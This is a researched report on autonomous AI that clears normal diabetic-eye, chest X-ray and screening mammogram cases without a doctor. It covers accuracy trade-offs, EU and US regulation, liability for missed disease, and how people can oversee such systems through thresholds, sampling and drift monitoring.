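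Autonomous AI screening for diabetic retinopathy may help most where patients have the least access to care. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins and found that AI screening was associated with more visits to eye specialists by African-American patients, who tend to arrive with more severe disease. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

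### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report for chest X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves all others to a radiologist. Before certification, it processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision at pilot sites, according to *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*. New customers first run it on old X-rays and reports to see what share it could safely take over. Oxipit puts that share at 15–40% of daily reporting.

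Oxipit also says that ChestLink has a sensitivity above 99.9%, meaning it wrongly clears fewer than 1 in 1,000 abnormal X-rays. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* cites a Danish study in which similar software had a sensitivity of 99.1% and a specificity of 28.0%. These figures give a d′ of only about 1.8, close to that of the mammography AI in the British data, so the high sensitivity comes mostly from a very cautious threshold.

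How safe this is depends on where the X-rays come from. In the Danish study, which included emergency and hospital patients, about 28% of the X-rays were normal. The table applies the study's accuracy to 1,000 X-rays with that mix and to 1,000 from an imagined clinic where 90% are normal.

| | Cleared | Abnormal among those cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 28% normal | 85 | 6.5, or 1 in 13 |
| 90% normal | 253 | 0.9, or 1 in 280 |

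The software clears about three times as many X-rays in the clinic, and its results there are about one-twentieth as likely to be wrong. A hospital should therefore ask what share of the cleared X-rays were abnormal among patients like its own, because sensitivity alone doesn't determine that share. Some of the abnormalities will be trivial, such as an old rib fracture.

The strict threshold is essential. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* tested ChestEye, another Oxipit product, which helps radiologists look for many kinds of abnormality. ChestEye labelled 93 of 263 abnormal X-rays as having no heart or lung findings. That is tolerable when a radiologist checks the output, but would be dangerous in a tool that issues final reports.

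It is unclear how many hospitals let ChestLink report alone. The imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 (Sectra, *Oxipit*). A month earlier, Oxipit (2026) announced that the German Medical Institute in Cyprus had chosen its software over two competitors after a test on more than 700 cases. The institute wanted the software to mark abnormalities, sort the worklist and fill in draft reports, tasks that leave the decision to a radiologist.

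### Normal mammograms

Under a European certification that Vara announced on 2 September 2026, its AI software may report screening mammograms without a radiologist if it classifies them as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read each of the others. The certification covers only organised screening programmes, so a woman who has found a lump still needs a radiologist (The Next Web, *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*).

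Vara says that PRAIM provided "an important evidence base" for the certification. But PRAIM tested radiologists who had AI support, and two radiologists read each mammogram, including those tagged "normal". The researchers could only calculate the effect of leaving those images unread. Nobody has observed how radiologists work when they see only the remaining images.

An earlier study came closer to the certified use. Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* describes how researchers from Vara and two cancer centres used nearly 1.2 million old mammogram images from eight German screening sites to simulate a scheme in which the software reports the likely normal cases and refers the rest. They concluded that the scheme could improve accuracy and reduce radiologists' work, though no radiologist had worked that way.

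In PRAIM, the software tagged about 59% of the examinations in the AI group as normal. Vara says its customers screen more than 250,000 women a month, although The Next Web found a figure of 150,000 on another company page. At the higher figure, if all those customers used PRAIM's threshold and let the software clear the mammograms it tags as normal, about 148,000 women a month would have mammograms that no radiologist read. About 19 of them would have a cancer that PRAIM's radiologists would have found, which is roughly 1% of all the cancers that screening would detect. The extra cancers that radiologists find with AI support might outnumber the ones missed, but they would be in different women.

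No rollout appears to have followed the certification by early December 2026. National screening guidelines must first permit a programme to leave mammograms unread by a human, and Vara does not expect programmes to switch immediately. The company argues that guideline committees had no certified product to consider until now. It credits the certification to a monitoring system that returns a site to full human reading if the results drift.

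### A device for one finding and a licence to practise

A licensed doctor may examine any patient and decide what to check for, but the FDA authorised the IDx-DR software only to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. In its decision, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, the FDA also specifies the camera, warns that the software does not screen for glaucoma, and says that physicians should review the result and advise the patient about any referral.

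Because the software checks only for retinopathy, it can clear patients who show signs of other eye diseases. In the American trial, it cleared six of the 11 people who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. These were not mistakes under the terms of its authorisation, but an ophthalmologist who noticed the sign would be expected to mention it. A patient who hears that an eye test found nothing may then skip the next appointment with someone who would point out the sign.

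According to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*, neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allows a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine. The start-up Certuma wants FDA approval for a chatbot that would check symptoms, diagnose and prescribe. A pilot in Utah already uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions, which isn't diagnosis, and people oversee its decisions for now.

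A general diagnostic AI would be much harder to test than IDx-DR. Abràmoff and colleagues could agree with the FDA in advance on targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity because IDx-DR had only one disease to detect. A general system would need targets for every disease it might have to diagnose, including those too rare to appear in any trial.

### What the approved systems have in common

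All three medical systems answer a narrow question, researchers can check the answers, and a person handles every case the software doesn't clear. The same is true of the scanners that clear checked bags. But the medical systems meet these conditions to very different degrees.

IDx-DR and Vara each look for one disease. ChestLink's only answer is "normal", but calling a chest X-ray normal rules out everything a radiologist might have reported. Oxipit's ChestEye looks for 75 findings.

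Some answers are also easier to check than others. A biopsy can confirm a breast cancer, although a missed one may take years to appear. For chest X-rays, the software's answers are usually checked against radiologists' opinions. In *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022) analysed 10,000 X-rays from Finnish primary care. They asked two radiologists to settle the cases where the software reported "normal" and the original report disagreed. Reviewing only those cases is a sensible use of the radiologists' time, but it can't uncover an abnormality that both the software and the original radiologist missed.

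All three systems meet the last condition in principle. With ChestLink and Vara, the image goes to a radiologist without the patient having to do anything. With IDx-DR, the patient has to make and keep an appointment. In the trial of young people, more than a third of those with an abnormal result did not do so.

The conditions seem necessary for approval, or nearly so, but they don't explain it. Looking only at approved systems misses others that met the same conditions but were held back. Eye screening in England meets all the conditions. In 2016, an evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes there found that software could replace the first human grader at a lower cost, with people grading every positive case and a random 10% of the negative ones. Yet according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, national programmes have not widely used such software, except in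 Scotland, which adopted automated triage in 2011.

Certified products vary widely, which is one reason for caution. Retinal Physician describes a test of eight European-certified systems on the same 201,438 English screening visits. The systems flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of the people who had no visible retinopathy. The best would have spared human graders 77% of their cases, and the worst 26%. All eight detected at least 95.8% of the most advanced cases, compared with 96.4% for human graders, so they differed mainly in how much work they saved.

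Whether AI decides without a doctor probably depends more on what it replaces than on how narrow its question is. The eye-screening system IDx-DR went to clinics where often nobody would have examined the patient's eyes, so almost any competent test was an improvement. In Europe, two experts already read each mammogram, so developers have to justify replacing both with software. This may be why breast screening got its first certified system eight years after eye screening, although its question is just as narrow.

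### The argument over reading alone

In 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI in radiology. Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that their letter objected to software that identifies normal examinations or rules out critical diseases. The societies argued that algorithms often did poorly when the patients or equipment changed, and that nobody had a reliable way to keep checking them after installation. They added that a radiologist uses context and notices things nobody asked about. They wanted evidence that AI worked under supervision first.

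The societies objected to automatic clearance, but not to every kind of autonomy. They suggested starting with software that looks through scans for unreported chronic disease, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, and alerts the patient's care team, which is close to automatic referral.

Five years later, the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol made the opposite case in an editorial in *Radiology*, the RSNA's journal. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* reports that they think radiologists who work alongside AI don't know when to trust it and when to trust themselves. They would give AI and radiologists separate jobs. AI could prepare the patient's history before the radiologist reads the image, or draft the report afterwards. It could also clear normal images and pass only the abnormal ones to the radiologist.

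The experiments on advice support the first half of this argument, since radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities did no better on average. Dividing the cases between AI and doctors avoids that problem, but that doesn't mean AI should decide the normal ones. The same experiments found that radiologists had useful information the AI lacked, and nobody uses that information when the AI clears an image alone. Rajpurkar and Topol don't support complete automation, and want pilot programmes that measure patient outcomes.

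Developers have addressed some of the societies' objections since 2020. ChestLink and Vara both ran under supervision for years, or at least on hundreds of thousands of images, before certification, much as the societies had asked in their letter. Vara's monitoring is meant to address changes in performance over time. The objection about unexpected findings still holds, as the missed signs of possible glaucoma show. It is weaker for screening mammograms, where radiologists look for little except cancer, than for chest X-rays.

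Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, went much further than Rajpurkar and Topol in 2026, saying that "a great deal of radiologists" could already be replaced by AI. Seth, who works for Rad AI, a company that sells software to radiologists, replies in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that this treats radiology as only image analysis. *AI and Radiology’s Evolving Clinical Role* likewise says radiologists do other work, such as reviewing scans with surgeons before a complex operation, and predicts that autonomous AI will remain unlikely until legal and social barriers change. These are good arguments against replacing radiologists, but weak ones against letting software report normal mammograms on its own, which would give radiologists more time to work with surgeons.

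*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review, argues that people and AI make partly different mistakes, so well-designed separate roles may let each make up for the other's weaknesses. This requires both to see the case, which can't happen when AI clears it automatically without a doctor.

A randomised trial could measure how many cancers clearance would miss. Radiologists would leave the clearly normal mammograms unread in one group, and researchers would count interval cancers in both groups. The trial would have to be very large because, at PRAIM's rate, 100,000 unread mammograms would include only about 13 cancers that radiologists would have found. That is too few to distinguish reliably from the ordinary variation in interval cancers between two groups of that size.

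## What do the rules require of the human, and who answers for errors?

European law will require that people can oversee a medical AI and stop it, but probably not that someone checks each of its results. The duty starts in August 2028 for medical devices and does not apply directly to baggage scanners. When software misses a disease, the patient's legal claim is mainly against the doctor if a doctor made the decision, and shifts towards the manufacturer and the clinic if not. In experiments, members of the public blame a doctor more for missing something if the AI had found it.

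### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include medical devices that contain AI and need an outside body's assessment before sale, as Vara's mammography software does. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

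- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" to ignore, override or reverse the output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

These are all abilities, so the article requires that a person can override a result, not that the person considers overriding each one. The whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the safeguards must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the safeguards into the system or specify them for the hospital to carry out. Another article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

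Article 14 identifies automation bias as a particular concern for advisory systems, which give people information or recommendations. But it requires only that overseers be aware of the bias, and awareness may not help much. Physicians trained to evaluate AI output still scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors. A hospital could therefore meet this requirement and still have radiologists who follow bad advice.

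*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight meets the law. Checklists are cheap, but ineffective oversight can pass them. Experiments can measure whether overseers catch errors, but they cost far more, and their results may not apply to other workplaces. For a mammography system, a checklist would confirm that radiologists had attended a course. In an experiment, testers would add some wrong outputs to the radiologists' worklist and count how many they corrected.

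### Can someone oversee mammograms that nobody reads?

Vara says the Act requires a human to stay "on the loop". Engineers use this phrase for a person who supervises a system and can step in, while a person "in the loop" approves each result. Neither phrase appears in Article 14, so Vara's claim is an interpretation.

The best argument that the article does not generally require a person to check every result comes from its last paragraph, which covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match from these systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The lawmakers could have required a human check of every result for all systems, but they required it for only one kind. The reference to a system's "level of autonomy" also suggests that they expected some systems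 to act without approval.

The best argument against letting AI clear mammograms without a radiologist is the article's requirement that a human be able to override the output "in any particular situation". If no radiologist opens a mammogram, nobody can reverse the report that it is normal. Vara could answer that a "situation" may be a site with a new X-ray machine rather than one woman's examination, and that the article requires only what is appropriate and proportionate. A programme could also let radiologists open any cleared examination if they had a reason to, although they would rarely have one.

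Vara's interpretation is probably the stronger one, but its monitoring software can't satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the article requires oversight by "natural persons". The software serves as a stop button by automatically returning a site to full radiologist reading when its results drift past set limits. Somebody must also understand the monitoring data and have the authority to stop the AI before the results reach a limit.

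No regulator has yet had to settle this. According to AuntMinnieEurope, Vara's certificate is for a Class IIb device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which is separate from the AI Act. MedTech Dive reports that Vara said its monitoring helped it meet the AI Act's oversight requirement, but that requirement does not yet apply to medical devices.

### When the duties start

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date its rules for medical devices would apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies that will assess products were late.

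If a system is on the market before that date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include software for a publicly run screening programme, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A manufacturer that sells only to private clinics could avoid the duties indefinitely by making no significant design changes.

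Medical AI rarely stays the same for that long. Vara updated its models three times during PRAIM. Whether an update ends the exemption depends on what the manufacturer planned. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A planned retraining might not count, but turning an advisory product into one that reports mammograms on its own almost certainly would, because that changes its purpose.

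The duties may also shrink before 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which of them it will limit for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. Article 14 is among the provisions it may limit. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move medical devices to the part of the Act where most of its duties don't apply directly, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. The final law moved only machinery. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

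### Baggage scanners

Aviation security equipment already gets the treatment that Parliament wanted for medical devices. Annex I of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists other EU product laws in two sections. Section A includes the law on medical devices, and Section B includes Regulation 300/2008 on aviation security. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and Article 14 isn't one of them. An airport that lets software clear cabin bags therefore has no duty under Article 14 to have anyone oversee the software.

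This gap may close, because Article 102, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 102 AI Act*, amends the aviation security law. When the Commission writes detailed rules for approving and using security equipment that contains AI, it must now take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on oversight. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026, five months after the Commission last amended its screening rules. According to the preamble to the 2026 changes, laws like this one are expected to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course". But the duty binds the Commission, not airports, and the Commission can take a requirement into account without copying it.

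For now, if a screener can't tell whether an item contains anything prohibited, aviation law requires staff to reject it or screen it again until the screener is satisfied. The European Commission kept this rule in 2023 when it allowed software that detects prohibited items to help screen the belongings of airport staff. The software may be used only in combination with an explosives detection system. Screeners normally may not review images for more than 20 minutes at a stretch, and they must regularly train and take tests in recognising threats. A supervisor answers for the quality of their work.

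These rules keep screeners alert and give weight to their doubts. They offer much less protection when the software clears a bag, because screeners can't doubt an image they never see. For those bags, aviation law relies on laboratory testing and national approval of the equipment before an airport may use it.

### When does a score count as a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by EU or national law, and explicit consent. The exceptions are narrower for health data, where an organisation needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

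In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the software produces. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the party receiving it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had worked out the score.

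The ruling concerned credit, and applying it to a mammogram takes care because a bank clerk may know little about an applicant except the score, while a radiologist can examine the same image as the software. PRAIM's radiologists accepted fewer than half of the safety-net alerts they saw, so they clearly weren't just following those alerts.

The "normal" tags are harder to judge. The court's test depends on how much the radiologist relied on the score, and a high rate of agreement with the tag can't establish that. About 95% of the tagged examinations never reached a consensus conference, but nearly all of those women were healthy, and radiologists would have passed most of them without a tag. Measuring reliance would require comparing the same radiologists' decisions with and without the tag.

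If no radiologist reads the mammogram, the processing is indisputably automated, but it is still open to question whether being told that her mammogram is normal affects a woman significantly. It changes nothing for most women, since a radiologist would have told them the same, but it could delay treatment by up to two years for a woman whose cancer the software missed. A court would probably consider what is at stake in this kind of decision rather than the typical outcome. If so, a screening programme would need each woman's explicit consent or a law that permits the practice.

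Article 22 hardly applies to bag searches. A search usually delays the passenger by only a few minutes, and an officer carries it out and decides what to do about anything found. The owner of a cleared bag has nothing to complain about. If the software misses a bomb, Article 22 gives the other passengers no rights, because the decision was not about them.

The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating them when the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

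### The American test

US law also distinguishes software that informs a doctor from software that a doctor depends on, but it uses the distinction to decide whether the FDA regulates the software at all. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it interprets that exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it revised on 6 January. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes, software has to meet four conditions to be exempt:

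- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

The FDA quotes the law's reason for the last condition, which is that the professional should not have to "rely primarily" on the software to diagnose or treat a particular patient. Suppose a program warns that two drugs interact and cites the guideline. A doctor can look up the guideline, check the patient's prescriptions and reject the warning if it doesn't fit. Because the doctor can catch the program's mistakes, the FDA has less reason to test it first. A system that decides can never qualify, because no professional reviews its decisions before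 it acts.

Software that analyzes images fails the first condition however good the radiologist is, so all the mammography and chest X-ray software in the earlier sections would count as a medical device in the United States. There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there, because a radiologist can study the image but not the reasons for a neural network's score of 35 out of 100. Heatmaps did little to solve this problem in most of the experiments.

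The 2026 revision relaxed one condition. The 2022 version treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device, partly because the FDA thought a single answer would cause more automation bias than a list of options. According to Hooper Lundy, the FDA will no longer enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The sepsis experiment somewhat supports this change, since physicians chose optimal treatments more often with a single recommendation than with several options.

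### The petition the FDA refused

Most radiology AI reaches the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows the FDA that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025. In October of that year, the agency received a petition on behalf of the developer Harrison.ai to waive the procedure for four types of software that detect, diagnose or prioritise findings. A company with at least one cleared product could then have launched similar ones without review if it agreed to monitor them once they were in use, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR).

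More than 45 comments arrived by the February deadline, and most opposed the exemption, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The RSNA, the radiologists' society that had urged caution on autonomous AI in 2020, called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful. The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026.

Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that one of the agency's reasons was its own experience. For one type of this software, the FDA had first put on hold every application it cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those applications came from companies that already had a product on the market, so a company's past clearance was poor evidence that its next product would be ready.

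The petition also argued that radiologists, who look at the images too, would readily notice if a change to the software made it less safe. The FDA rejected this argument. Whether a radiologist and the software agree or disagree about a patient, often nobody knows whether either is right until after a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, a doctor can't tell for certain whether an alarm is true or false without a biopsy.

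This is a good argument, and it weakens the case for treating an advisory system as safe just because a doctor makes the final decision. A radiologist can correct some individual errors but may not notice that a new version makes 10% more of them, since each error looks like an ordinary disagreement. The argument also explains why the FDA reviews advisory software before sale. The agency did offer manufacturers a faster route for updates, a "predetermined change control plan", in which it and the manufacturer agree in advance which changes the manufacturer may make and how it will test them.

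### Three ways to miss a cancer

If the first inspection misses a patient's cancer and the patient sues, the claim depends on who or what made the mistake.

| What happened | Main question for the court | Who is likely to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI missed the cancer and the doctor agreed | Would a competent doctor have found it? | The doctor or the hospital, and perhaps the manufacturer |
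| The AI found the cancer and the doctor overruled it | Would a competent doctor have dismissed the alarm? | The doctor or the hospital |
| The AI cleared the patient and no doctor looked | Was the product defective, or did the clinic misuse it? | The manufacturer or the clinic |

When a doctor decides, a harmed patient usually sues for negligence and must show that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused the harm. An AI's wrong advice is not a defence by itself, because the doctor was supposed to judge it. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) examine cases of right and wrong AI advice and conclude that US doctors are safest when they provide the usual care, whatever the AI recommends. That encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they already think. They would then lose most of its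 value, which comes from the cases where its advice differs from their judgment and is right.

The standard of care will shift if most competent radiologists come to use AI. Ignoring its alarms or reading scans without it could then look careless.

Since juries decide many American malpractice cases, researchers have tested how ordinary people judge these situations. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told more than 1,300 US adults about a lawsuit in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants read that no AI was involved, some that an AI had missed it too, and some that an AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

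In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, compared with about 73% when the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, 50% did, though the drop from 56% could be due to chance. The results for the cancer case followed the same pattern. Overruling a correct AI therefore made the radiologist look considerably worse, while agreeing with a wrong one gave little or no protection.

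A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits will recall every patient the AI flags, because few patients sue over a false alarm, while a missed cancer that the AI had flagged is strong evidence in court. In MASAI, radiologists chose not to recall most of the women whom the software had flagged as extra high risk. Under American liability rules, each of those decisions would have put the radiologist at legal risk, even if it was sensible. Radiologists could still reject an alarm but would have less reason to, so an advisory system would begin to work like automatic referral.

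Information about the software's errors can reduce this pressure. Some of Bernstein's participants also read that half of the AI's alarms were false, and in the brain-bleed case they were much more lenient towards the radiologist who had overruled it. Real alarms in screening are wrong far more often, so a radiologist's lawyer would want the jury to know the rate. In MASAI, they were wrong for about 13 in 14 of the women with the highest risk score.

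Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found a different asymmetry in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an experiment with about 2,000 US adults. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a cancer drug or an unusual one, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged the physician more reasonable for accepting advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection. Together, the two experiments suggest that people see the AI as a kind of colleague whose opinion a doctor needs a good reason to reject. However, both used short written descriptions, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, argue with one another and see the patient.

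### When no doctor decided

When a device acts alone, there may be no doctor whose judgement a court can examine. The American Medical Association's policy, which is not law, is that developers of autonomous AI are in the best position to manage liability for its errors and must accept that liability, including by carrying insurance.

A new European directive on product liability makes this kind of claim easier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, a court can presume one.

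Even so, a missed disease doesn't prove that the software was defective. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, it knew from the trial that the software would miss the disease in some patients. If it misses about the same share in a clinic, it is working as the regulator expected. A patient who loses sight after such a miss could find that the manufacturer sold a sound product, the clinic used it correctly and no doctor made a mistake. Patients whose radiologists miss a cancer without being negligent are in the same position today. But they can at least ask whether the radiologist read their scan carelessly, whereas a patient whose disease the software missed would probably have to show that it performs worse than it should across thousands of patients.

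Aviation handles liability very differently. In the United States, airport screeners are mostly federal employees, so a claim over their mistakes would usually be against the government. A 2002 law called the SAFETY Act also limits how much the maker of an approved anti-terrorism technology can owe after an attack. Congress wanted companies to sell such equipment without fearing that lawsuits would ruin them. Manufacturers therefore have less to lose in court if their equipment misses a bomb, which makes the government's testing more important.

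### Britain's learner plates

The UK has not yet decided how to regulate medical AI that changes after approval. In September 2026 an independent commission set up by the medicines regulator, the MHRA, published *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) after hearing from more than 12,000 people. Its central proposal is staged approval, which *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the "L-plates" on a learner driver's car. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and receive fuller authorisation once shown to be safe in real use. Monitoring would continue for as long as the product was in service.

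HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes the early stage, in which manufacturers would work with hospitals that had shown they were ready to manage AI to collect the evidence for full approval. This resembles the supervised use of ChestLink and Vara before certification, except that the regulator, not the company, would set the conditions for moving past this stage.

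The commission also wants to spread responsibility through contracts between manufacturers and hospitals. These would set out which risks each side controls, so that front-line staff are not "left carrying the full weight" once a product is in use. The commission asks the health department to bring organisations together to make sure patients can get redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. A taskforce of English lawyers and judges has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, so a person or an organisation must always answer for it.

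None of this is law. The government has promised a formal response, and it will have to deal with two public demands that can conflict. In workshops with 78 people, the Health Foundation, a research charity, found that accuracy was their top priority and that they saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. A regulator can't always deliver both, because an AI is sometimes more accurate alone than with a doctor who can overrule it.

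## How can people oversee a system whose decisions they do not check one by one?

People can oversee such a system by setting its threshold for flagging a bag or a patient, rechecking samples of its decisions, monitoring its results for changes, and switching it off when something goes wrong. These checks can expose a fault that affects thousands of cases, which someone approving one case at a time would probably miss, but the fault is usually caught too late for the individual patient or flight. Supervisors also need staff who can do the work without the software, and studies have found mixed results on whether doctors who use it keep that skill.

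### What each control can catch

| Control | What it can catch or prevent | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each case | A mistake in that case, before it does harm | Mistakes the person would also make, and a slow rise in the error rate |
| Setting the threshold | A poor balance between misses and false alarms | Threats or tumours that the software scores like harmless cases |
| Rechecking a sample | A high error rate across many cases | Most individual misses, and anything the rechecker also misses |
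| Watching for drift | A change in the images, the equipment or the results | A fault that was there from the start |
| Stopping the system | Further harm, once somebody knows about the fault | Harm already done |

Suppose a clinic buys an X-ray machine whose images look slightly different, and the software starts to score some tumours too low. A radiologist who reads every image can catch those tumours but may not notice a pattern. Someone who compares the results before and after the purchase is more likely to find the cause. But if the software misses one unusual tumour in an otherwise good year, no statistic will show it, and only a person looking at that image could find it.

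### When approval becomes a formality

Many policies rely on a person approving each decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this often gives false reassurance. Green's 2021 draft surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from the evidence that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green's explanation that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. Green adds that requiring human approval can make matters worse, because it makes officials feel safe adopting a poor algorithm.

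The experiments with screeners and doctors partly support this. Screeners cancelled about half of the correct alarms for bombs hidden in laptops, and experienced mammogram readers found far fewer of the cancers their software had missed than they did when working without the software.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator mostly has to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to something that almost never changes, and taking over requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge warned, in a line that *AI and the ironies of automation* quotes, that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". *The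 ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that people without the skill can't even monitor properly, since they don't know what to look for.

Bainbridge wrote about industrial control rooms, where the operator may do nothing for hours. A radiologist who confirms hundreds of "normal" tags in a row is busier but almost never has a reason to disagree.

Such a person can also end up taking the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents and their press coverage, and found that responsibility can fall on someone who had little control over the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, describes a moral crumple zone as one where the nearest human operator takes the impact, which protects the technology. A radiologist who had two seconds to confirm each "normal" tag would be in that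 position. If the radiologist missed a woman's visible cancer, she would have a case against the radiologist, although the hospital set the pace and the software did most of the reading.

### The case for keeping the human check

These arguments are strongest against checks that people lack the time or knowledge to carry out. Where people can recognise the target, they catch the machine's mistakes. Screeners, for example, caught most of the complete bombs that their detector missed. Green's evidence is a good reason to test whether a particular check works before relying on it, but not to abandon checks in general.

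Software errors can also spread more widely than a person's, because a faulty update affects every clinic that installs it, while a tired radiologist affects only one worklist. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker raises the concern that a biased AI could make errors on a massive scale if nobody supervises it.

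Human readings also make it possible to measure the error rate. PRAIM could count the cancers among examinations tagged "normal" only because radiologists had read them all. A programme in which radiologists no longer read those mammograms would need another way to count the cancers in them.

In breast screening, having a person check every mammogram need not add much work. In MASAI, reading every mammogram at least once took about 1,150 readings per 1,000 women, compared with over 2,000 under double reading. If software cleared the 59% that PRAIM's software tagged "normal", and one or two radiologists read each of the others, a programme would need 410 to 820 readings per 1,000 women. That is a considerable further saving, but more than half of the possible saving is available while a person still looks at every image.

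### How Vara monitors its software

Vara, whose software may now report clearly normal mammograms alone in Europe, relies on a second program to supervise it. The company calls this program ATMON, for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring. Vara describes it roughly as follows:

1. ATMON sets and monitors an operating point for each site. This is the threshold that determines which mammograms count as clearly normal, and with it the balance between cancers missed and work saved. Sites may need different thresholds because their machines and patients differ.
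2. It tracks changes in the X-ray hardware, since software can score images from a new machine differently.
3. It checks that the system is working and follows "daily performance signals".
4. It watches how many cancers the site detects and how many women it recalls.
5. If any of these signals moves outside set limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

Vara says it has tracked every case since its AI entered clinical use in 2019, and it also offers the monitoring to customers who don't let the software report alone. But this is the company's own description. Vara gives no figures for the limits and doesn't mention rechecking a sample of the cleared mammograms. An outside body assessed the product before certification, but The Next Web reports that Vara has not said which one.

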